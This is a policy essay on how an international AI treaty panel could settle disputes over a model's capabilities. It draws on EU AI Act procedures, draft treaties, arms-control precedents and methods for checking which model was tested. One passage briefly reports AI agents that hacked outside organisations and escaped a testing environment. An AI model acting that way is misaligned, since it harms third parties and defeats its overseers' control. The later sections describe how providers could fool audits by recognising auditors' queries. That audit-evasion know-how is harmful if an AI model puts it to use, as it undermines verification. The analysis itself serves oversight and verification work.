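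Under Article 90, the scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give the facts and the reasons, and a simple majority of the panel's members can adopt it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Suspicion is a much lower standard than a finding, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert.

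Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model after an alert about concrete risk, but it doesn't mention alerts that a model meets Article 51, even though these are closer to a capability finding. This makes little difference in practice, since the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

A similar gap affects testing, and it could matter more. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes, which are to check the provider's compliance when the information it supplied is insufficient and to investigate the risks of "models with systemic risk". Neither purpose plainly covers a model whose classification is in doubt. The Commission could reply that notification is one of the provider's obligations, or rely on Article 90, which lets it use its enforcement powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter". Both replies seem reasonable, but a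 provider could dispute them to delay a test.

Once an evaluation begins, the Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, extends this access to the weights and the computers that host the model. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This should make it harder for a provider to learn the tests and train its next model to fail them.

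A provider can object to an expert, for example because the expert has recently worked for a competitor. The Commission may end the appointment because of the objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This is a demanding standard for a provider, which may know little about the expert's contracts.

Under the same regulation, a provider that faces a fine receives preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can see the documents the Commission relied on, with confidential parts removed. None of these protections expressly applies to a provider that contests its classification. A treaty's expert body could reasonably adopt them, because a ban would cost a developer more than most fines.

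### No known challenge so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Up to early December there was no publicly reported case of a provider contesting a classification. A provider may have objected in private, since Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish objections or its answers to them. It does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no official list appears to be public yet.

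In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so the Office evidently already has a view on which providers have such models. It hasn't publicly identified the providers it asked about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. That investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, which is a separate question from how models are classified.

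The lack of challenges is unsurprising, because a leading developer can hardly argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced models, and it may find extra paperwork less trouble than a public dispute with its regulator. A developer facing a ban would have much more reason to dispute the classification. The Act's procedure has therefore not yet been used for the kind of dispute that a treaty panel would have to decide.

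### A ban that depends on compute

The most detailed draft treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration, disclaim expertise in international law and say many of its numbers are guesses. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

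This threshold is based purely on ability, and no panel could apply it directly, because a successful demonstration would leave nobody to report it and a failed one would prove little. The draft therefore relies on limits that inspectors can check before anyone builds such a system. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one tenth of the figure in the EU's presumption, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds these limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. Unlike the EU's procedure, it gives the developer no express right to prove otherwise.

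Capability matters mainly for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. States must report these runs in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which may monitor them and demand checkpoints. If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause "until they deem it safe for the training run to proceed". The order can cover a whole class of runs, including runs that have raised no concern.

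The draft doesn't define "worrisome" or set a test or standard of proof. It also doesn't specify which part of the agency issues the order. States may appeal against excessive delay in the agency's review of a planned run, but the draft provides no express appeal against a pause. If State B's model had scored 3 in 10 on Simulation 1 during training, the agency could stop the run, and State B would have no agreed threshold to cite as evidence that the agency was wrong.

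Such broad discretion has some justification. If the threshold were a precise score, a developer could stop training just short of it, and an agency that had to prove danger might act too late. The order is also formally temporary, so a mistaken one would do less harm than a mistaken permanent ban. But the agency alone decides when to lift it, and a pause without an end date could have the same effect as a ban.

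A state that disagrees could try the general dispute procedure in Article XI of the draft, which covers concerns about how the treaty is working as well as possible violations. The state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the complaining state may ask the agency's Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the agency's technical staff gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, but it doesn't have to obtain an independent expert finding.

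The Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority without a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough. No rule requires a member to stand aside when its own model is in question. The members would decide both what the model can do and how to respond, including whether to call for sanctions, whereas a separate expert panel would keep the technical finding apart from the political decision.

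The agency may also require evaluations of models that developers trained within the limits. Its own officials run the tests. Other states may get only a summary, and they can't access the model unless its owner agrees, so State A could not repeat the test to check the agency's result. The stated purpose of these evaluations is to inform changes to the treaty's limits. A worrying result might lead the agency to lower the compute limit for everyone, but the draft has no procedure for making a finding about the model itself.

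The most serious gap is that a state may act before the Council has decided anything. If there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, a state may take protective action, including cyber operations and military strikes on computing facilities. Such action should be a last resort, and outside emergencies the state must try other measures first. But the state judges the evidence itself, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. If the state is wrong, it could do irreversible damage before any expert has examined its assessment.

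### Caps and audits

Other proposals need less judgment about capability, or give that judgment to different people. Andrea Miotti's draft treaty caps compute. Under a cap alone, the only question is whether a training run exceeded the limit. State B's model would be lawful below the cap even if it completed the simulated attack in all ten attempts. A cap would remove most arguments about scaffolds and scores, but it is a poor substitute for a capability rule if small models become dangerous.

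The proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on audits by AI safety institutes. An audit can detect a dangerous ability that a compute figure would miss. But the laboratories that reported 6 in 10 and 3 in 10 could both be such institutes, each acting in good faith under its own procedures. The treaty would still need a body to decide between their reports, and would have to give it access to the model and both sets of records.

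## Three arms control disputes over what a weapon could do

No international body has yet ruled on what an AI model can do, but states have often argued about whether a weapon exceeded a performance limit. In February 2003 a panel of experts took two days to answer that question about an Iraqi missile. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had no independent panel to turn to, argued for much longer about missile defences and the size of nuclear tests.

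### Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. Between December 1998, when UN inspectors left the country, and November 2002, when they returned, Iraq developed two new missiles, the liquid-fuelled Al Samoud 2 and the solid-fuelled Al Fatah. In December 2002, Iraq declared that both had flown beyond the limit in tests, according to the *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) of UNMOVIC, the UN commission in charge of the inspections. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, gave the longest flights as 183 km for the Al Samoud 2 and 161 km for the Al Fatah (quoted in Cordesman, *The Great Iraqi Missile Mystery*, 2003).

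*UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely 2003, Associated Press) reported that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the limit on 13 of 40 test flights, by no more than 20 miles (32 km). The missile would have been legal under a rule like the one in the invented dispute, which sets the threshold at half of all attempts.

Iraq protested that missiles with full warheads and guidance systems would fly shorter distances. The physics is correct, because the same engine and fuel give a heavier missile less speed. Aaron Karp, a missile specialist at Old Dominion University, told Hanely that the Iraqis had a point and that there was surely "a heavy version and a light version". Victor Mizin, a former inspector, said that range is very difficult to establish precisely because it depends on the launch and flight profile as well as the payload.

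A monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in 1991 had already dealt with this objection. It extended the ban to any delivery system capable of a range over 150 km "regardless of payload", according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005). So the missile's range with a light load mattered, even if Iraq intended to use a heavy one. A treaty on AI would need a similar clause about scaffolds. Without one, State B could argue that its developer never gives the model the tools that State A's laboratory used.

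The panel met at UN headquarters on 10 and 11 February. China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States had nominated its members, and Russia had nominated an expert who was unable to attend. According to Blix's letter to the Iraqi government (Blix, 2003, *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*), the panel worked from four computer simulations that experts from four countries had run on data declared by Iraq. Such simulations calculate a missile's range from figures such as its mass, thrust and burn time. Iraq could not easily reject the result, because it had supplied the data and any false figures would probably have understated the range.

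The panel concluded unanimously that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC's report to the Security Council used the words "inherently capable". In a 1999 report quoted by Cordesman, an earlier UN commission, UNSCOM, had used the same words about another Iraqi missile, the J-1, although Iraq said its longest test flight was only 134 km. Inspectors could therefore conclude that a missile was capable of a prohibited range even if it had never flown that far or, like the Al Samoud 2, had stayed within the limit on most of its flights.

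*Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* (Aita, 2003) reports that the Al Fatah exceeded the range limit in 8 of 33 tests. The panel made no finding on the missile because Iraq first had to clarify the data it had supplied. Evidently the panel did not think a few long flights were enough without reliable information about the missile. This caution gave Iraq an incentive to leave its data unclear, since the other missile, which had adequate data, received an adverse finding. UNMOVIC had reduced the benefit of delay by asking Iraq, before the panel met, to stop flight-testing both missiles. A treaty on AI could likewise restrict a model's release until its developer has answered a panel's questions.

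The panel assessed only what the missiles could do. UNMOVIC then applied the Security Council's resolutions and classified the Al Samoud 2 as a prohibited weapon. On 21 February it ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, their warheads, the production equipment and the related software and documents, starting by 1 March. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Yuri Fedotov, called the experts' report inconclusive and asked for more study, according to Islamweb's *UN Experts Say Iraqi Missile System Violates Rules*. It would have been harder for Russia to object if a Russian expert had joined the unanimous conclusion.

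People also disagreed about how much the extra distance mattered. Mizin thought the breach "isn't particularly worrisome" and saw the ban as largely a political move. Cordesman replied to such arguments that the extra range was equivalent to a warhead about 50% heavier. The panel didn't have to settle this because its task was to compare the missile with the limit.

Iraq had tried to persuade UNMOVIC that the missile was within the limit, but it accepted the order after the panel's calculations showed otherwise (Blix 2003, *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*). By 17 March inspectors had overseen the destruction of 72 missiles and 47 warheads (joint press statement published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 2003). Inspections then stopped with 25 missiles remaining (Arms Control Association, *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*), and a US-led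 invasion began three days later. Nobody had time to resolve the question of the Al Fatah, which had a stated range of 144 km (UNMOVIC, *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities*). The finding on the Al Samoud 2 led to disarmament but didn't prevent the war, for which the US and British governments had given much broader reasons.

In its later review, UNMOVIC concluded that range is easy to judge when a missile is far beyond the limit, such as the Scud-B, which could fly about 300 km. A missile near the limit requires expert judgment. If such a missile is still in development, range alone is an "insufficient criterion", because the builders can later change the fuel load, the payload or when the engine shuts off.

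UN inspectors had therefore also imposed design limits that they could check with less room for argument. One limited the diameter of liquid-fuelled missiles to 600 mm. At a fixed length, a missile's fuel capacity grows with the square of its diameter, so when Iraq widened the Al Samoud from 500 mm to 760 mm, it made room for (760/500)², or about 2.3 times, as much fuel. Iraq never formally accepted the design limits, but it kept to them while inspectors were in the country. Limits on an AI model's training compute can likewise be checked with less room for argument than limits on its capabilities.

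### The ABM Treaty and missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's strategic missiles, the long-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads from one country to the other. Both countries also had missiles for shooting down aircraft, and a good enough one might hit an incoming warhead. Article VI therefore banned giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and testing them "in an ABM mode".

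The treaty defined neither phrase. The phrase about testing was easier to apply, because each side could watch many of the other's tests by radar and satellite. Before signing, the United States gave examples of what it would count as testing, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. In the mid-1970s it complained that the Soviet Union had used the radar of an air-defence system, the SA-5, to track strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet side replied that the treaty allowed using such radars for range safety and instrumentation, but the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a fuller definition of testing in an ABM mode.

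They found capability harder to judge. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration examined whether newer Soviet air-defence missiles could also counter strategic missiles, and judged the evidence insufficient to decide. The problem grew after the Cold War, when the United States started to develop faster interceptors against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in 1991. Any interceptor that could stop a missile with a range of 3,000 km would have some chance of stopping one with a range of 10,000 km. A strict reading of Article VI would have banned much of this work, while a loose one would have let a country build a nationwide defence under another name.

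The usual way to separate the two kinds of missile is by speed. If we ignore the atmosphere and the height at which the engine stops, a missile on the most efficient path needs a speed *v* given by

v² = (2GM/R) × sin(θ/2) / (1 + sin(θ/2)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the mass and radius of the Earth, and θ is the angle, measured from the Earth's centre, between the launch point and the target. For a range of 3,500 km the formula gives about 5.2 km per second, and for 10,000 km about 7.2. A warhead comes back down at roughly the speed at which it left, so an interceptor has much less time to deal with one from a strategic missile.

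On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two statements based on such figures. Together they are known as the demarcation texts, because they marked the boundary between permitted and prohibited defences:

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of target missiles in tests | no more than 5 km per second | no more than 5 km per second |
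| Range of target missiles in tests | no more than 3,500 km | no more than 3,500 km |
| Agreed status | permitted under the ABM Treaty if tests stay within these limits | no general permission; each state judges its own systems, subject to consultation |

The texts also banned space-based interceptors for this purpose. For the slower interceptors, the parties replaced an argument about what a system could do with two things they could measure, the interceptor's speed and the kind of target it had faced. They could not agree on a general answer for faster interceptors, which might stay within the test limits and still be able to stop strategic missiles. That possibility had worried the drafters in 1972.

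The argument for relying on tests was that no government would depend on a defence to protect its cities if it had never tried that defence against the missiles it had to stop. This is persuasive for a national defence, which has to work the first time, but less so as a claim about capability, since an untested interceptor might still work. A cautious opponent planning its nuclear forces might have to assume that it would.

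No expert body applied the figures to a disputed interceptor. Russia's parliament approved the texts in 2000, but President Clinton never submitted them to the US Senate, where many Republicans opposed limits on missile defence. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the texts never entered into force.

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy released by about 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. Neither country ratified the treaty for sixteen years, but both said in 1976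 that they would respect the limit.

Each side had to estimate the other's yields from a distance. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away record how much the ground moves. Seismologists convert the size of the movement, after correcting for distance, into a magnitude *m*. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which an increase of one means ten times as much movement. They then estimate the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from a formula of the form

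m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

They find *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to explosions whose yields they already know. American scientists knew the yields of many tests in Nevada. For tests in hard or water-saturated rock there, the seismologist J. R. Murphy published the following formula in 1981:

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

The main Soviet site for large tests was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the rock is different. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs a good deal of the waves' energy. The older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site lets more of it through, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992), in *Seismic yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River test site*, fitted this formula to tests there:

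m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

Suppose that the Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons at Shagan River. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to this magnitude calculates that log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, and concludes that the yield was about 467 kilotons. A legal test now looks like a breach by a factor of three. Smaller tests look too large as well:

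| Actual yield at Shagan River | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | about 169 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | about 321 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | about 467 kilotons |

Without a correction, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit. American officials knew that the two sites differed and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but experts disagreed about its size. For a 150-kiloton test, the two formulas differ by 0.40 units of magnitude, so an analyst who subtracts only 0.20 would still estimate a yield of about 264 kilotons.

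In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Later reports repeated the charge. Many seismologists thought that the correction was too small, and in 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) and concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

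The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem, and a 1974 protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct site so that both could fit their formulas properly. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, which the United States delayed in part because it doubted that it could verify the limit. The delay kept it from receiving data that would have helped it do so.

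In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment, exploding one nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each country planned a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons and let the other's scientists measure it at the site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which they lowered a cable into a hole beside the explosive. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses showed how much of it remained intact at each moment, and so how fast the shock wave was moving. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gave an estimate of the yield that didn't depend on the rock between the test site and a distant seismometer.

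Both sides also recorded the explosions with seismometers, so they could compare the seismic and cable estimates of yield. One explosion at each site was a small sample, and the cable method had errors too. But the Soviet test gave American scientists a magnitude and an independent yield estimate for the same explosion at the site in dispute. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of 96 earlier tests there, which gave researchers much more data. A new protocol in 1990 allowed measurements at the test site for explosions with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October.

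### Where the likeness to AI holds and fails

The yield dispute resembles the disagreement between State A's and State B's laboratories, because in both cases the parties have numbers from instruments they haven't calibrated against each other. The panel could borrow the idea of the joint experiment and have both laboratories test a model they both hold, each with its own scaffold and scoring. If State A's laboratory got much higher scores on the same model, its 6 successes in 10 on State B's new model would need a different interpretation. But a single correction might not work for every model, because a scaffold that helps one model a great deal may do little for another, just as a formula fitted in Nevada gave the wrong yields for tests in Kazakhstan.

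A nuclear explosion also has a single, fixed yield, and the cable was a separate and more direct way to measure it. Evaluators have no equivalent for measuring a model's ability, only more tests and transcripts. Better measurement brought the two superpowers closer together because they already agreed on what they were measuring. The two laboratories may not agree on that, particularly if one allows tools that the other excludes.

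Under the ABM Treaty, as with AI models, there was no sharp line between a permitted ability and a prohibited one. A model that is good at finding and repairing software faults will usually have some ability to attack software. The treaty's demarcation texts specified the speed and range of test targets. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly specify how difficult a simulated network has to be before a model's success counts as crossing the threshold.

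Limiting tests would work much less well for AI. Flight tests are visible from outside a country, but a developer can run thousands of simulated attacks on its own computers without anyone noticing. A ban on testing models against difficult networks would also stop evaluators from finding out which models are dangerous. A government would be reluctant to rely on an untried missile defence, but a criminal might lose very little if an attack with an untried model failed.

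The Al Samoud 2 is the closest parallel because the dispute was about what the missile could do under conditions its owner said it would never use. The panel could answer because only a few conditions mattered and they were well understood. Engineers can calculate how a lighter warhead or a longer burn changes a missile's range. Without such changes, the range stays roughly the same from year to year, and a much larger increase requires new engines or tanks, a factory, and usually test flights that other states can see.

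A better scaffold can raise a model's ability without any change to the model. Anyone with access to the model can then use the scaffold, and there is no factory to inspect. No formula would have let the panel predict the improvement. A treaty could ban models capable of an attack "regardless of scaffold", modeled on the payload clause, but the panel would then have to judge software that nobody has written yet. The panel could instead find that State B's model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with a named scaffold, but that finding can remain correct after a new scaffold has made the model dangerous.

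## Which model a finding is about

The UN panel's finding that the Al Samoud 2 could exceed its permitted range covered both variants Iraq had declared, and inspectors could count the missiles at the factory. An AI model's name identifies it much less reliably. Developers change models without renaming them, and they can sell the same weights under two names. A panel therefore has to state exactly which model its finding covers, and somebody has to check that the model in use is the same one.

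### One name, two results

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model failed to complete a second test, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack involving industrial control equipment.

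In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Chance may explain part of the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates. The treaty in the invented dispute bans a model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts, so it would allow the first checkpoint and ban the second, although both were named Claude Mythos Preview.

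METR, a research non-profit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, also tested the model, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes METR as saying it had access for a limited period in March. He also quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic, who said after the May results that AISI had tested the model Anthropic shipped to its first partners. If Graham is right, the April results were for a weaker version than the one those partners received. The labels "early" and "newer" don't show whether METR's version matched either of AISI's.

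### Two names, one set of weights

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, describes them as two configurations with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra filters for subjects such as computer security and biology. When a filter detects a forbidden request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they have chosen to let another model take over.

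Three laboratories could therefore test the same weights on network attacks and report three different results. The one using an app would mostly measure Opus 4.8, the one with a direct connection would record refusals, and the one with access to Mythos 5 would measure the weights themselves. In Anthropic's test of exploiting faults in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In another of its tests, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic published no separate security scores for Fable 5 because it expects them to be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. The successor it released in September also comes in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models.

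A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic limited its help with building advanced AI models in ways users could not see, such as altering their requests or adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic announced this in the system card but did not notify users when it happened. After a strong reaction, it switched within 48 hours to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A laboratory that tested the model's skill at AI research during those two days might have recorded a poor score without knowing why.

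### A minimum description

At least six things can change while the name stays the same:

| What changes | Are the weights the same? | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | no | more training usually adds ability, sometimes a lot |
| Later fine-tuning | no | can add or remove skill in a narrow field |
| Compression, which rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run | no, but close | usually a small loss of ability |
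| System prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every request | yes | can make the model more cautious or change how it approaches a task |
| Safeguards | yes for filters, no for refusal training | refusals, or answers from another model |
| Scaffold | yes | can turn failure into success |

A finding should therefore describe the weights, the configuration and the date. If State A's laboratory had recorded all three, the panel in the invented dispute could write:

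> The checkpoint of Model M that the developer saved on 2 April, at 16-bit precision and without later fine-tuning, completed Simulation 1 in 6 of 10 attempts between 10 and 14 May. The laboratory ran a copy held by the panel, with the filters off and no system prompt. It used version 2 of Scaffold S and allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt.

An annex would contain a fingerprint of the weights, the code of the scaffold, the date of the test, and settings such as how much randomness the laboratory allowed in the model's answers. The date matters most when the laboratory has no copy of the weights and must use the developer's service, which the developer may change overnight. The panel can then at least compare the test with the developer's records of what it was running at the time.

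Such a description takes little effort to write, but a developer may object that it reveals trade secrets, such as the wording of its system prompt. The panel could keep those parts confidential and publish only their fingerprints. Anyone who later obtained the prompt could then check whether it matched the published fingerprint.

### Proving that two copies are the same

The usual way to identify a computer file is by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If both laboratories publish the hash of the weights they tested, the panel can see whether they tested the same model.

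Matching hashes only prove that two files are identical. If the hashes differ, the second file could be a much stronger model, or the same model in another file format. A hash also doesn't prove which file a company's servers are running, since the company could calculate it from one file and load another. Hashes would be a poor way to define what a treaty bans, because a developer could change one weight and claim to have a new model.

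Custody of checkpoints solves part of this problem. The developer deposits a copy of the weights with the panel, and both laboratories test that copy. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website gives the agency the right to demand checkpoints, including the final model. Custody needs very secure storage, because anyone who stole the copy would have the capability that the treaty is meant to control. It also relies on the developer to hand over the right file, since State B could deposit a weak checkpoint and sell a stronger one.

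*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), proposes using special hardware to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the weights and code it has loaded. If the hash from the evaluation matches the hash from the running service, users are getting the model that evaluators tested. Inspectors could also re-run parts of the training and compare the resulting weights to check that the tested model is the one the developer says it trained.

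*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the auditor and the developer load the model, the test questions and the testing code into sealed hardware. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. The researchers demonstrated this with ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published.

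The method works only if nobody can break into the hardware. In the invented dispute, State B could have the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers and intelligence services could try to break in. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a usable version was one to four years away, and they doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Both sides also have to approve the testing code in advance, which suits a fixed list of questions better than an evaluation in which the testers keep changing their approach. Scher and Thiergart's fallback is to send inspectors to watch the tests, which needs no new technology but gives foreigners access to valuable secrets.

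### Testing a model through its interface

State A may have no weights, no inspectors and no special hardware, only an account with State B's developer. It can still compare the answers it gets with answers known to come from the declared model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.
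2. The auditor takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The average count is *a* for pairs from the trusted copy, *b* for pairs from the service, and *c* for mixed pairs.
3. The auditor calculates the distance a + b − 2c.
4. The auditor shuffles the answers at random between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

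Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If the service runs the same model, pairs with one answer from each should also agree at about 20 positions, and the distance is about 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If those pairs agree at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as compression or hidden marks in the text, about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. The test also detected fine-tuning in more than half of trials after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used code and the test used encyclopedia text. It was much weaker against the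 mildest compression and sometimes failed to tell closely related models apart.

Other researchers have looked for ways to defeat such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed version, but the programs did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a system prompt could make other companies' models claim to be Meta's Llama. A provider could do the most damage by recognising an auditor's questions and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that tests needing unusual queries can be defeated in the same way.

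These researchers had in mind a company that secretly uses a cheap model to save money. Under a ban, State B would have the opposite incentive, to give inspectors a weak model and favoured customers a strong one. Recognising the auditor would work just as well for this purpose. No test of an interface can detect a model that the developer never connects to it, such as one it uses only inside the company.

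Honest providers also complicate testing, because they choose different settings for randomness and add their own system prompts. To allow for this, *API-TAIL* (2026), by a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the declared model, adjusts for the settings of the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain surprising. Its false-positive rate was no more than about 7% for any of 26 honest services. With 200 requests, when another model had secretly answered a tenth of them, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected nothing in the main comparison once the researchers had allowed for honest differences. When the substitute was an earlier release of the same model family running on the developer's own platform, *API-TAIL* detected the same rate of swapping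 42% of the time with short answers and fixed settings, but never with the longer answers and default settings that ordinary users get. The company has an interest in promoting its own method, and other groups have yet to confirm the results.

An auditor using *API-TAIL* needs the declared model's weights, so either the weights must be public or the panel must hold a copy. Without the weights, an auditor can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. The panel would store several hundred answers on the day of the evaluation, and State A could check every month whether new answers still came from the same distribution. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the model had become more capable.

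A laboratory also has to be careful about where it gets access to a model. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, so researchers there may go through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They examined 24 model services from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check that the right model was answering. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A low score from State A's laboratory might only mean that it had tested something else. Zhang and colleagues add that a service that passes the check once may still change later.

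### When a finding covers a model's relatives

A panel cannot test every version of every model, so a treaty needs rules on when a finding about one version applies to others. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, had a strict rule of this kind. It limited missiles that carried several warheads for separate targets, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a particular missile carried. So once either country had tested a type of missile with such warheads, every missile of that type counted towards the limit, even if it carried only one warhead.

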